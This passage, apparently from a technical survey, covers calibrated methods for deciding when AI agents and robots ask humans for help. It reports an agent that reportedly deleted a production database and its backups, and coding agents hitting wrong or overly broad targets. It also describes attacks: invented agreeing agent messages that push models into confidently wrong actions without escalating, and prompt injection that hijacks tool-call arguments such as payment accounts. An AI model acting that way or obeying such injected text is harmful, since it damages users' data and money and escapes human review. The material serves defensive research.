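Noorani and colleagues tested this on 50 people in 1,000 interactions. Each participant saw a cluttered image for one second and guessed the number of target shapes by giving three consecutive numbers. An assistant based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which saw a noisy version of the image, replied with its own set. The participant then looked again for half a second and revised the guess. Three versions of the assistant had different limits.

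The error rates settled near their targets even though new participants kept arriving. With the strictest version, participants who started with the right number abandoned it in 5.1% of trials where the assistant made no harm error and in 35.3% of trials where it made one. With another version, participants who started with a wrong number corrected it in 35.8% of trials when the assistant's set included the right number and in 6.4% when it didn't.

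These gaps may partly reflect difficulty, since the assistant probably drops the right number more often on confusing images, where people waver anyway. The comparison between versions is better evidence because participants were randomly assigned to them. In that comparison, a looser limit on harm also led more people to give up correct answers.

The person's error rate depends on the options the robot shows, so a developer can't measure it once and subtract a fixed 10%. The method also needs to learn the correct answer after every conversation. This is easy in a counting game but uncertain in a kitchen, where a user may move the bowl to the right place without telling the robot.

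### Answers from other agents

Other agents' messages can also change a planner's scores. Developers sometimes have several language models debate a question, then use a conformal set to decide whether to act on the result. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), the system acts if the set contains only one answer and otherwise escalates to a person. It escalated 81.9% of the 586 cases in which the models agreed on a wrong answer and 31.9% of the 3,434 in which they agreed on the right one. When it acted on a consensus, it was wrong about 4% of the time, compared with 15% for accepting every consensus. Simpler rules based on a single confidence number caught nearly as many of the wrong answers (79% to 80%).

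Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, attacked this kind of system. They calibrated four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then showed the models the same questions with an invented conversation of six short messages, such as "I think this answer is (B)", in which other agents all gave the same wrong answer.

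With a 90% target, coverage fell to 74%. Conversations in which the agents disagreed, or agreed on the right answer, raised it to about 94%. The questions were the same throughout, and only the probabilities the models gave to the right answers changed.

Average coverage understates the damage from an attack. Hu and Su combined the four models into one predictor and looked at the tenth of questions just above the cut-off, where the model was unsure but the set still contained the right answer. Coverage there fell from 87% to 47%. An attacker doesn't need to know the right answers to find such questions. Attacking only the 10% on which the system reported the least confidence cut coverage on them from 92% to 52%. Overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%, which a developer might ignore.

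The rule for escalating to a person also failed. On 12% of the questions where the invented conversation changed the combined model's best answer from right to wrong, the final set contained only the wrong answer, so the system acted on it. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested, this happened on 71% of such questions, even though it was the most confident model when answering alone.

Reweighting the calibration cases can't help, because the questions haven't changed and so every weight equals 1. Separate cut-offs for each model still left three of the four models at 61% to 74% coverage. The remaining options make the system escalate nearly everything, as in these results for the combined model under pressure.

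| Calibration | Average set, out of four answers | Questions on which the system acts alone | Acts on the wrong answer, among flipped questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering alone, ε = 0.10 | 2.4 | 9.2% | 12.1% |
| Answering alone, ε = 0.05 | 3.3 | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| Under the same pressure, ε = 0.10 | 3.1 | 3.6% | 2.6% |

Without pressure, the system in the first row acted alone on 44.6% of questions. Calibrating under pressure restored 90% coverage, but it requires the developer to know in advance what the attacker will write, and a developer who knew that could delete the messages instead.

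Hu and Su tested small open models on exam questions, not a working multi-agent product, and some models were much more susceptible to pressure than others. Gemma-2-9B kept its 90% average coverage under pressure, though its coverage on unsure questions still fell to 71%. Hu and Su suggest that developers measure how often each candidate model changes a right answer when others disagree. They also suggest that a system that reads other agents' messages shouldn't act without asking a human merely because its prediction set holds one answer.

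In S-ATLAS, each robot's planner receives the choices that earlier robots made. The calibration missions include those choices, so the scores already reflect ordinary influence between robots. But the missions don't include faulty or hijacked robots that report false choices, and robots that read such messages could become confident enough in a wrong action to stop asking for help.

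## Language agents that use tools: thresholds without a fixed list of options

In the examples so far, the agent picks from a list, such as KnowNo's five lettered options or the 28 actions of a household robot. An agent that writes code, calls online services or operates a phone has no such list. If someone asks a coding agent to delete the old backups on a server, it can remove them by name, remove everything older than a month, or move them to a folder that empties automatically, and it can write each command in dozens of ways.

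The rule "ask unless the set holds exactly one action" works badly for these agents. Many commands can do the same job, so the set would often hold several acceptable ones and the agent would ask needlessly, as KnowNo can when either a Coke or a Sprite would do. Errors also vary more in severity than they do in a kitchen. Reopening a wrongly closed bug report takes a minute, but a deleted database may be impossible to recover. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent working on a test environment reportedly deleted the production database and its backups.

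Methods for these agents therefore mostly assess a single proposed action instead of comparing options. The agent proposes the action, a separate model estimates how risky it is, and the agent goes ahead only if the estimate is below a cut-off.

### Conformal risk control

Ordinary conformal prediction bounds how often the set leaves out the right action, counting every miss the same. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended it to bound the average of a loss, which can be larger for some mistakes than for others. The loss must have a known maximum *B* and must never rise as the agent becomes more cautious.

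Let *L*ᵢ(τ) be the loss that the agent would have caused in calibration case *i* with a cut-off of τ. It is zero if the action's risk score was above τ, because the agent would have stopped, and otherwise it is the harm the action did. For a risk budget α, the developer picks the largest τ for which

(*L*₁(τ) + … + *L*ₙ(τ) + *B*)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where *n* is the number of calibration cases. The expected loss in a new, exchangeable case is then at most α. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the formula gives the same cut-off as ordinary conformal prediction.

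Suppose a developer rates the harm of 99 past commands from a coding agent on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means losing the customer database. Five of the commands did harm. The developer accepts an average loss of 0.02 per proposed command.

| Harmful command | Risk score | Loss | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears a cache that takes an hour to rebuild | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Closes the wrong bug report | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
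| Overwrites a colleague's draft | 0.38 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Restarts the wrong test server | 0.52 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Deletes the customer database | 0.61 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The total loss plus 1, divided by 100, may not exceed 0.02, so the total may not exceed 1. The first four commands keep the total within that limit and the fifth pushes it over, so the cut-off is just below 0.61. The agent runs any command that scores below 0.61, and otherwise shows the command to the user and asks.

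If the developer had counted every mistake as 1, the budget would have allowed only one. The cut-off would have dropped to just below 0.25, and the agent would have asked many more questions to prevent errors that are easy to fix. The cut-off also depends on the risk model. If the model had scored the database deletion at 0.30, the total at that point would have been 1.2, and underestimating this one disaster would have lowered the cut-off to just below 0.30.

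The proof starts with a hypothetical developer who also knows the loss in the new case. This developer picks the largest cut-off at which all *n* + 1 losses average α or less. Since the new case is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, its expected loss is at most α. The real developer doesn't know the new loss and uses the worst possible value, *B*, instead, so the real cut-off is never higher than the hypothetical one. A lower cut-off can only reduce the loss, so the bound still holds.

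Because the formula includes *B*, guarding against rare disasters requires many labelled commands. Suppose losing the database counts as a loss of 10,000 minutes and the user accepts an average loss of 2 minutes per command. The developer then needs at least 4,999 labelled commands, even if the agent would have done no harm in any of them.

The requirement that caution never raises the loss also rules out the most natural target, the expected-cost rule's sum of the harm from wrong actions and the cost of questions. A more cautious agent does less harm but asks more questions, so the sum can rise or fall. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with such a loss, the algorithm's expected loss can come arbitrarily close to *B*. They can repair this by replacing each loss with its highest value at that setting or any more cautious one, but the repair is useful only if the loss already nearly meets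 the requirement. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) bases its guarantee instead on stability, which roughly means that adding or removing one case barely changes the chosen setting. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) addresses a related difficulty that arises when the adjustable setting governs the agent's whole distribution of actions. For now, a developer who wants a standard guarantee has to bound the harm and accept whatever ask rate results.

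### CORA: a risk budget for a phone agent

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A mistaken tap can send money, share photos or grant an app access to the user's contacts. CORA leaves the agent unchanged and checks each action before it happens.

1. The agent proposes an action from the current screen, such as a tap on "Transfer".
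2. A model called the Guardian scores the risk of that action between 0 and 1, given the user's goal, the screen and the recent history.
3. If the score is at or below the calibrated cut-off, the phone carries out the action.
4. Otherwise, a second model, the Diagnostician, writes an explanation and picks one of three responses: ask the user to confirm, have the agent reconsider, or abort.

Only the first of those responses interrupts the user. This is better than asking whenever the score is bad, because an agent that has misread the screen can often correct itself. CORA also freezes the user's goal at the start and treats text on the screen only as evidence, so that the agent doesn't mistake a malicious message for an instruction.

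Feng and colleagues tested CORA on two public benchmarks and on Phone-Harm, their own set of 150 harmful and 150 ordinary phone tasks. They report that CORA balanced safety, usefulness and interruptions better than rival safeguards and kept harm within the budget.

The budget formula bounds harmful executed actions as a share of all proposed actions. The error rate among the actions that the agent carries out on its own can therefore be higher than the budget, as with KnowNo's ε. Feng and colleagues, however, describe a budget of 0.01 as meaning that no more than 1% of the agent's autonomous actions are harmful.

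A 1% budget also has no effect if fewer than 1% of proposals are harmful, because an agent that carries out every proposal already meets it. This is probably the normal situation for someone who uses a phone agent to order groceries. The bound applies to each action separately, so the risk adds up over a long task. A tighter budget helps with these problems, but a budget of 0.1% needs at least 999 labelled actions.

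### Separate budgets for the parts of a tool call

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, July 2026) examines another weakness of using a single risk score for a whole action. A tool call consists of an operation, such as "send email", and several arguments, such as the recipient, the body and the attachments. The paper studies prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or email hijack the agent. For example, when a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, hidden text in the email might replace the account number. Text from an email may reasonably shape the body of a reply, but it should never determine where money goes.

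Rahman and colleagues sort arguments into six roles: target (where the action goes), credential (the authority it uses), command (what it executes), content (ordinary text), and selector and control, which cover the rest. An argument is violated if untrusted text changed it against the user's wishes.

Suppose 12 of every 100 arguments are targets, roughly the share in their tests. An agent that lets through one violated argument in 100 meets a 1% budget for all arguments together. But if that argument is always a target, one target in 12, or about 8%, is wrong. A developer who sees only the total can't tell this case from one where every violation is a harmless change to some text. To be sure of 1% for targets, the developer would have to cut the total budget to 0.12%, and the agent would then block a lot of harmless content.

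As in the kitchen, the remedy is a separate budget and cut-off for each group. Roles make convenient groups because a developer can assign them once for each tool without foreseeing every dangerous request. When an argument's score is too high, the software restores a trusted value if there is one, and otherwise blocks the call or escalates to a person. The score measures how much closer the argument is to the untrusted text than to the user's request, so it reflects outside influence on the agent, not the agent's confidence.

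The tests used recorded runs of six models on AgentDojo, which simulates banking, office, chat and travel tools, and InjecAgent, another prompt-injection benchmark. On InjecAgent, a single 10% budget for the whole call gave an overall violation rate of only 2.9% but let through every attacked target. The table compares the methods across the six models, and its last column gives the share of harmless arguments that the software blocked or changed.

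| Method | Successful attacks | Tasks done, suspect calls blocked | Tasks done, suspect values restored | Harmless arguments affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One budget for the whole call | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Fixed threshold for each argument | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Separate budget for each role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

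Separate budgets stopped every attack, but the agent finished fewer than a third as many tasks when the software blocked suspect calls. Many users would prefer the fixed threshold, which let through 2.1% of attacks and interfered far less. The comparison may be too harsh on the stricter methods because it used recorded runs, and a live agent could find another route after a block.

Grouping by role mattered more than the conformal calculation. When Rahman and colleagues applied the cut-offs to new attacks and models without recalibrating, both fixed and conformal cut-offs for each role met the 2% target budget in every condition. Conformal calibration helped when they recalibrated on the new conditions. It met the budget 97.5% of the time, compared with 89.4% for fixed cut-offs.

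Rare roles are harder to calibrate. The calibration sets held between 0 and 22 credentials, but a 1% budget requires 99, so the method pools credentials with targets and commands. The guarantee then covers the pool as a whole, and in principle most of the violations could be credentials. It also doesn't cover the choice of tool, the order of calls or steps the agent omits.

### When a group of models should act

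Budgets can also govern agents that consult each other before acting. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (June 2026) had three language models debate multiple-choice questions for up to four rounds. The options still form a list, but the trigger depends only on an estimate of whether the leading answer is right, not on the size of any set.

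After each round of debate, the software records the average probability that the models give to their leading answer and that answer's lead over the runner-up. It finds the 128, 256 or 512 calibration questions with the most similar numbers at that stage and calculates the share that the group answered correctly. It then subtracts one allowance for differences between those questions and the new one, and another for chance. If the result passes a threshold, the system acts. If not, the models debate another round or, after the fourth, the system passes the question to a person.

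The user sets a budget for wrong actions as a share of all questions. The method reserves five percentage points of this budget for statistical bad luck and for information lost by reducing the debate to two numbers. A 15% budget therefore leaves 10%, and the system acts only if its cautious estimate of being correct is at least 90%. With the paper's settings, the method lowers that estimate by at least 7.6 points to allow for chance, even with 512 similar questions, so the system can never act on a budget below about 13%, even if the group answered every similar question correctly.

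| Benchmark | Budget for wrong actions | Questions on which the system acted | Accuracy when it acted | Wrong actions, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (logic) | 31% | 27.9% | 88.9% | 3.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (exams) | 38% | 71.1% | 93.9% | 4.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 22% | 75.5% | 97.1% | 2.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 33% | 84.4% | 96.4% | 3.0% |

Wang and colleagues emphasize that their method used only 9–12% of each budget for wrong actions, while conformal risk control used 18–82% and acted on nearly every question. But using most of a 31% budget is within what the user allowed. Their own figure is low partly because they chose each budget so that the system would use no more than a tenth of it on held-out training data. An ordinary confidence threshold, tuned to act equally often, came within half a percentage point of their method's accuracy on all four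 benchmarks. A user who wants to limit wrong actions to 3% of questions could tune that threshold without setting a 31% budget.

The guarantee also depends on two assumptions that data can contradict but not confirm. The allowance for differences between questions must be large enough, and the two numbers must capture nearly everything relevant in the debate.

### How often agents ask without a trigger

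Most coding and research agents have no calibrated trigger and ask for help only when the language model happens to produce a question. Ji and colleagues measured how often agents ask in DevOps, the work of running software and the servers it depends on. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 routine tasks, such as deleting a stale branch of a code project or restarting a service, each based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. Every task is worded in 32 ways that vary how clear the intended action is, how precisely the instruction identifies its target, and whether the target is a contained system or a shared one where mistakes spread. Each agent ran all 2,208 instructions in an isolated container with confirmation prompts switched off, and a program then checked what had changed.

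| Agent software and model | Asked | Right action and nothing more | Wrong target or too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7% | 36.8% | 46.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% | 15.5% | 32.6% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 19.8% | 27.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% | 21.4% | 27.0% |

Among only the runs in which the agent acted, 55.8–67.8% hit the wrong target or went too far.

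Codex-5.1-mini asked the user questions three times as often in its maker's own software as in OpenCode, and Ji and colleagues suspect that a built-in tool for asking explains the difference. Yet the rate of harmful actions didn't change, because the extra questions came in cases where the agent otherwise succeeded or stopped at a plan.

The agents noticed missing targets to some degree and asked more often as the target became vaguer. When they acted anyway, the share of correct actions fell from 67.9% with a precise target to 8.6% with the vaguest. The potential damage made almost no difference to how often they acted, which was in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones, although the expected-cost rule calls for many more questions when a mistake would do more damage.

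A risk score would have to stop about 98% of DeepSeek-v4's harmful runs to cut their share from 46.3% to 1%. The benchmark's automatic verdicts are the kind of labels that conformal risk control needs. The models tested are fairly small or no longer current, so the strongest agents may do better.

Research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, ask even less. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied how three junior researchers reworded their questions after a disappointing answer. The first versions usually lacked a limit on scope, a precise term or a preference about the answer. The team removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three benchmarks and gave the original and edited questions to three agents.

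When all three kinds of detail were missing, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13–18% of runs, and two smaller models built for research, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, asked in 0.2–2%. When one kind was missing, no agent asked in more than 9.5% of runs. On one benchmark, scores for how well the reports met the original need fell by 60–65%. The citations supported the claims as well as before, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect that the report answered a different question. Reports in which the agent stated an assumption and carried on usually lost more quality than those in which it noticed nothing, perhaps because agents mainly notice large gaps.

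### Agents with instructions to ask

Agents ask much better questions when their instructions tell them to ask. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) makes three ambiguous versions of each of 750 programming problems, by removing the goal, removing a technical requirement or replacing a precise term with a vague one. In their first replies, eleven coding agents raised 77–87% of the key points that needed clearing up. The agents differed more over a whole conversation, with GPT-5-Coder recovering 95% of the missing requirements in an average of 1.5 turns and CodeLlama-70B recovering 39%. Asking matters a great deal on these problems, since GPT-4o solved 89% of them with the ambiguity resolved and 9% without. That gap is larger than a user would normally see, because few people leave out the goal of a program altogether.

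*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 tasks built from software jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent first questions a simulated client, with no limit on the length of the conversation, and then writes the software with no further contact. GPT-6 Astra did best of nine models, passing every acceptance test on 67% of tasks. Two weaker models also did the tasks under other conditions.

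| Information available | GPT-5.6 Luna, tasks passed | GLM-5.3 Flash, tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial request only | 6% | 5% |
| Questions to the client first | 49% | 39% |
| Questions at any time while coding | 26% | 13% |
| Full requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

The agents decided when to stop asking questions, and they stopped too early. When they stopped, the client had fully disclosed only 34–54% of the hidden requirements on average, depending on the model. The simulated client may explain part of the shortfall, because it answered what the agent asked and volunteered little else.

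In the third row, agents that could ask whenever a doubt arose did much worse than agents that had to finish asking first. SWE-Clar suggests that late answers left the agents mixing old assumptions with current requirements. The same problem could affect any trigger that fires in the middle of a task.

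## Training agents to ask by reward

In the methods described so far, separate software compares a score with a cut-off to determine whether the agent may act. Developers can instead make asking for help one of the agent's actions and use reinforcement learning to train the agent when to take it. The agent attempts each task many times, a formula called the reward scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely.

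### A price for each question

If the reward counted only success and the person always answered correctly, the agent would learn to ask at every opportunity. The reward therefore has to include a price for asking. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, score each conversation with an assistant as

reward = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (words in the final answer),

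where accuracy runs from 0 to 100. If a question raises the expected accuracy by δ, asking pays when δ is greater than α. This is the expected-cost rule with α as the cost of a question, except that the agent never calculates δ. Training favours asking in the kinds of situation where it has paid off.

One test question asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, which could refer to the men's or the women's team. Suppose a guess scores 50 on average, while asking first or answering for both teams scores 90. If a single answer takes 5 words and a double answer takes 25, the best choice depends on how much the reward deducts for asking a question and for each word.

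| α | β | Guess | Ask, then answer | Answer for both teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 45 | **75** | 65 |
| 30 | 1 | 45 | 55 | **65** |
| 50 | 3 | **35** | 25 | 15 |

Berant and colleagues include the penalties for answer length and for asking questions in the model's input and vary them during training, so that one model can suit both a driver who can't read long answers and someone at a desk who dislikes follow-up questions. A second language model simulates the user.

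Lucky guesses complicate the training. If the assistant guesses the men's team and the simulated user happens to mean that, the conversation scores better than one with a question. Berant and colleagues therefore average the reward for each pattern of actions over all possible meanings, and train only on conversations that follow the best pattern. The trained model, based on Google's Gemma 2 9B, adjusted its behaviour to the penalties, including ones not used in training. Models that were only given the penalties in a prompt didn't adjust, even when they reasoned about them step by step.

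An agent that learns this way also needs many expert answers. In *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Singi, He and colleagues (2023) trained agents to cross simple grids with traps. The agents could ask an expert for the best next move at a fixed penalty. Each agent made about 70,000 expert calls in training, far more than a human could handle.

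Their alternative, HULA, needs no expert during training. The agent learns to predict its total future reward *R*, as many such agents do, and also *R*². Together these give the variance of the reward,

Var(*R*) = E[*R*²] − E[*R*]²,

which is high when the agent could do either very well or very badly from its current position. In use, the agent calls the expert wherever the variance passes a threshold. HULA did about as well as the penalty method in the trap grid. In a grid with a risky shortcut, the penalty method scored higher, because its agent had learned to head for the shortcut and call for help there, while HULA took the long way round. Variance can also miss cases where help matters most. An agent that is certain to fail on its own has no variance, so HULA would not call the expert.

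### A robot that asks which cup

*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trains a simulated household robot on a task called Ask-to-Act. The user might ask for "the cup" in a home with several cups, meaning a particular green one. The robot has to explore to find the cups, work out which one the user means, and deliver it. At each step it either picks one of 116 skills, such as going to the sofa or picking up an object, or asks a yes-or-no question about the object's appearance, location or size.

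The reward has five terms. *K* is the smallest number of questions that can identify the object.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Completing the task | +10 |
| Reaching a subgoal, such as picking up the right cup | +2.5 |
| Asking a useful question | +1/*K*, for up to *K* questions |
| Asking a question beyond the budget | −0.05 |
| Taking any step | −0.01 |

Llama 3, a language model, identifies which questions are useful. Before training, it receives a text description of the whole home and the target object, and generates the subgoals and every efficient sequence of questions. The robot never sees this description. If four cups of different colours stand on the same table, "Is it the red cup?" earns a reward and "Is it on the table?" earns nothing. A language model also generates the user's yes-or-no answers in advance. Ramrakhya and colleagues allowed only three types of question because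 training took 50 million steps, and running a language model at each one would have been very slow.

The robot was tested in homes it hadn't seen, and then on harder tasks in those homes, such as telling apart three or four objects when it had only practised with two. The question ratio is the number of questions asked divided by *K*.

| Method | Success, unseen scenes | Success, unseen tasks | Question ratio, unseen scenes | Question ratio, unseen tasks |
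|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, full text description of the home | 96.2% | 94.7% | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o, text description of what it has explored | 61.8% | 49.2% | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o, camera images | 25.2% | 19.8% | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.2% | 34.1% | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Training by reward | 89.8% | 65.2% | 2.6 | 2.5 |

The last two rows are for the same small model, which has half a billion parameters. The supervised version learned from about 40,000 successful demonstrations. On the harder tasks, it asked fewer questions than the minimum needed, so it must often have guessed.

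The robot completed 0% of tasks when the reward contained only +10 for success and a small penalty for each step, presumably because an untrained robot almost never finds, identifies and delivers the right cup by chance, so it had no successes to learn from. With rewards for subgoals but not for questions, success in unseen scenes rose to 34.9%, about the same as the 37.3% from picking a matching object at random and delivering it perfectly. That robot asked 3.8 times the minimum number of questions and apparently gained little from them. The robot learned the housework from the subgoal rewards, but it learned what to ask only when individual questions were also rewarded.

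The reward-trained robot still asked far too many questions. On a task that needs three, a ratio of 2.5 means seven or eight questions about one cup. The small penalty for asking probably explains much of this. A question beyond the budget reduces the reward by 0.05, plus 0.01 for the step. Training also discounts later rewards by 1% per step, so the delay takes away up to about 0.1 more. An extra question therefore increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of earning the 10 points by more than about two percentage points.

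Ramrakhya and colleagues also trained separate robots with budgets of *K*, *K* + 1, *K* + 2 and *K* + 4 questions. Robots with larger budgets succeeded more often and had a higher question ratio. This approach requires a separate training run for each preference, whereas Berant and colleagues' model can switch between different penalties for asking after a single run.

### An explorer that calls its operator

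An exploring robot has a simpler choice, since it can only carry on or alert its operator. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to make this choice for robots that map tunnels and similar places. When the robot gets stuck, the operator can place a waypoint on its map to guide it out.

The policy is trained offline, using only recorded runs. These cover 134 simulated missions, split into more than 99,000 overlapping sequences. Offline training can overestimate the value of actions that are rare in the records, so the method lowers its estimates for those actions.

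The network also predicts how much progress the robot will make alone and how much the operator's help will achieve. These predictions don't trigger alerts directly, but learning to make them shapes the network's internal representation of the situation, which it uses to estimate future reward.

At each step, the robot earns +1 if it has explored new ground and −1 if it hasn't. Alerts have their own terms.

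| What follows the alert | Reward |
|---|---|
| The operator helps and the explored area grows by Δ | 1 + 10/(1 + e^−Δ) |
| The operator helps and the area doesn't grow | −1 |
| Nobody helps and the robot makes progress anyway | −1 |
| Nobody helps and the robot stays stuck | +1 |

This formula rewards progress that follows help, whether or not the help caused it. Any growth after help earns at least 6 points, compared with 1 point for progress made alone. If Δ is in square metres, the reward has almost reached its maximum of 11 by 5 square metres, so a large rescue earns little more than a small one. A robot that would have freed itself a moment later still earns the full bonus if it alerts the operator first. The formula also doesn't account for the operator's time, since it penalizes an alert only if the alert turns out to be useless.

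Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 simulated situations with and without help, and the robot explored 7.7 square metres more with it. The trained policy mostly sent alerts when it predicted that the robot would make little progress alone. Among those cases, it sent alerts more often when it predicted that help would work. The reward seems to have produced sensible behaviour here, though it could encourage unnecessary alerts in a robot that often recovers by itself.

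The policy was compared in simulation with a fixed rule and with a simpler score-threshold method that uses the same two predictions. The fixed rule sends an alert when the robot has barely moved for 12 seconds or has explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The score-threshold method sends an alert when predicted progress is below 0.2 and predicted helpfulness is above 0.2. The simulated operators imitated either experts or novices from an earlier study of 27 people.

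| Method | Area explored, expert help | Area per alert, expert help | Area explored, novice help | Area per alert, novice help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 199 m² | 8.3 m² | 190 m² | 4.7 m² |
| Score thresholds | 219 m² | 14.6 m² | 205 m² | 10.8 m² |
| Reward training without the predictions | 220 m² | 17.4 m² | 199 m² | 14.8 m² |
| Reward training with the predictions | 232 m² | 21.1 m² | 217 m² | 16.7 m² |

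The score thresholds achieved nearly 60% of the full policy's gain in area over the fixed rule. A policy trained by reward without the predictions explored about as much as the score thresholds with expert help and slightly less with novice help. A developer who can train the two predictors could therefore get much of the benefit by setting two cut-offs.

Jiang and colleagues then tested the policy on 20 people, mostly novices, who supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors. Each person did three 10-minute sessions in random order, one each with no alerts, fixed-rule alerts and learned alerts. Throughout, they also had to check whether the robot had identified objects correctly.

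| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (NASA-TLX questionnaire) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The learned policy explored 14% more ground than the fixed rule with about a third fewer alerts, and its workload score was significantly lower than those of both alternatives. The fixed rule scored slightly higher on trust, but the differences in trust were not significant. Jiang and colleagues suggest it scored higher because it is easy to understand, since people expect an alert from a robot that has stopped. People rated the two kinds of alert as about equally useful.

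Workload was highest without alerts. Participants said alerts saved them from constantly watching the robot while they checked objects. A well-timed request can therefore reduce effort for a supervisor who would otherwise have to watch, whereas the expected-cost rule treats every question as a cost.

The study with people left out the score-threshold method, so it doesn't show whether reward training beats two cut-offs with real operators.

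### Rewards for language agents' questions

Language agents can ask about anything, so their rewards must also distinguish good questions from bad ones. The most direct approach is to award fixed points. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, built a benchmark called AskBench by removing details from exam-style questions or inserting false claims into them. Each item has a checklist of what the model must clear up. During training, a larger language model compares each of the model's messages with the checklist and awards points.

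| Model's message | Points |
|---|---|
| Answer before the last turn | −2.0 |
| Question that covers nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
| Question that covers part of the checklist | +0.8 |
| Question that covers the whole checklist | +1.0 |
| Right answer on the last turn | +1.0 |
| Wrong answer on the last turn | −1.0 |
| Another question on the last turn | −2.0 |

Training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, raised its accuracy on questions with missing details from 33.2% to 61.5%. The trained model cleared up every missing point before answering in 67.9% of cases, up from 21.4%. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, without this training, reached 56.7% accuracy and cleared up every missing point in 12.4% of cases.

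The trained model also asked more when it had no need to. On a separate benchmark, the original model answered every clear request directly, while the trained one did so for only 62.5%. A version trained on false claims answered 50% directly. These rates are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests that the test had as few as eight clear requests, but a drop is to be expected from this reward. Every training request had something missing or wrong, so the model never practised on one it should have answered at once. As written, the formula also deducts 2 points for an early answer even if it is correct. The version trained on false claims asked a redundant question in 46.3% of the false-claim cases, compared with 0.8% for the original model.

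CIGAsk doesn't need a checklist for each question. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, measure how much the user's reply helps a frozen copy of the model, one that doesn't change during training, to predict the right answer:

gain = log P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(right answer | conversation without it).

If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. The method multiplies this by 0.3, so the agent receives 0.42 for the question, plus a score between 0 and 1 for the final answer.

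The model can't learn when to ask from the gain alone, because a conversation without questions has no gain to score. The reward therefore has a second term, which depends on whether a human annotator marked the request as ambiguous.

| Request | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

With these four rewards, asking is better when the model's estimated probability *b* that a request is ambiguous is above one third. The expected reward is 0.6*b* − 0.3 for asking and −0.3*b* for not asking. If not asking about a clear request earned +0.3 instead of 0, the threshold would be one half, so the uneven rewards make the model more likely to ask.

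Li and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about financial tables, such as the size of a tax loss when the table lists two years. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how many words it shared with the correct one.

| Training | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without the gain | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
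| Without the ambiguity term | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Answer score only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Gain measured by the model in training | 0.607 | 23.3% | 9.8% |

When rewarded only for its final answer, the model learned to ask very little, much as the household robot learned nothing when rewarded only for success. The last row shows why the frozen copy should measure the gain. When the model in training measures it, the reward for the same question can change as the model changes.

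The full method is less selective than one would expect from its score. About 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, but at the rates in the first row, the model asks a question on roughly 36% of all requests, and six in ten of those questions are needless. Needless questions do it little harm in this test, since the simulated user always answers.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar reward to agents that use tools. A small second model, the clarifier, monitors a customer-service agent and can ask the user a question after each tool call. Its reward is the increase in the log probability of the user's true goal, averaged over the goal's words. Staying silent gets a reward of zero. A needless question tends to distract the model and lower that probability, which makes the reward negative even without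 a separate penalty for asking.

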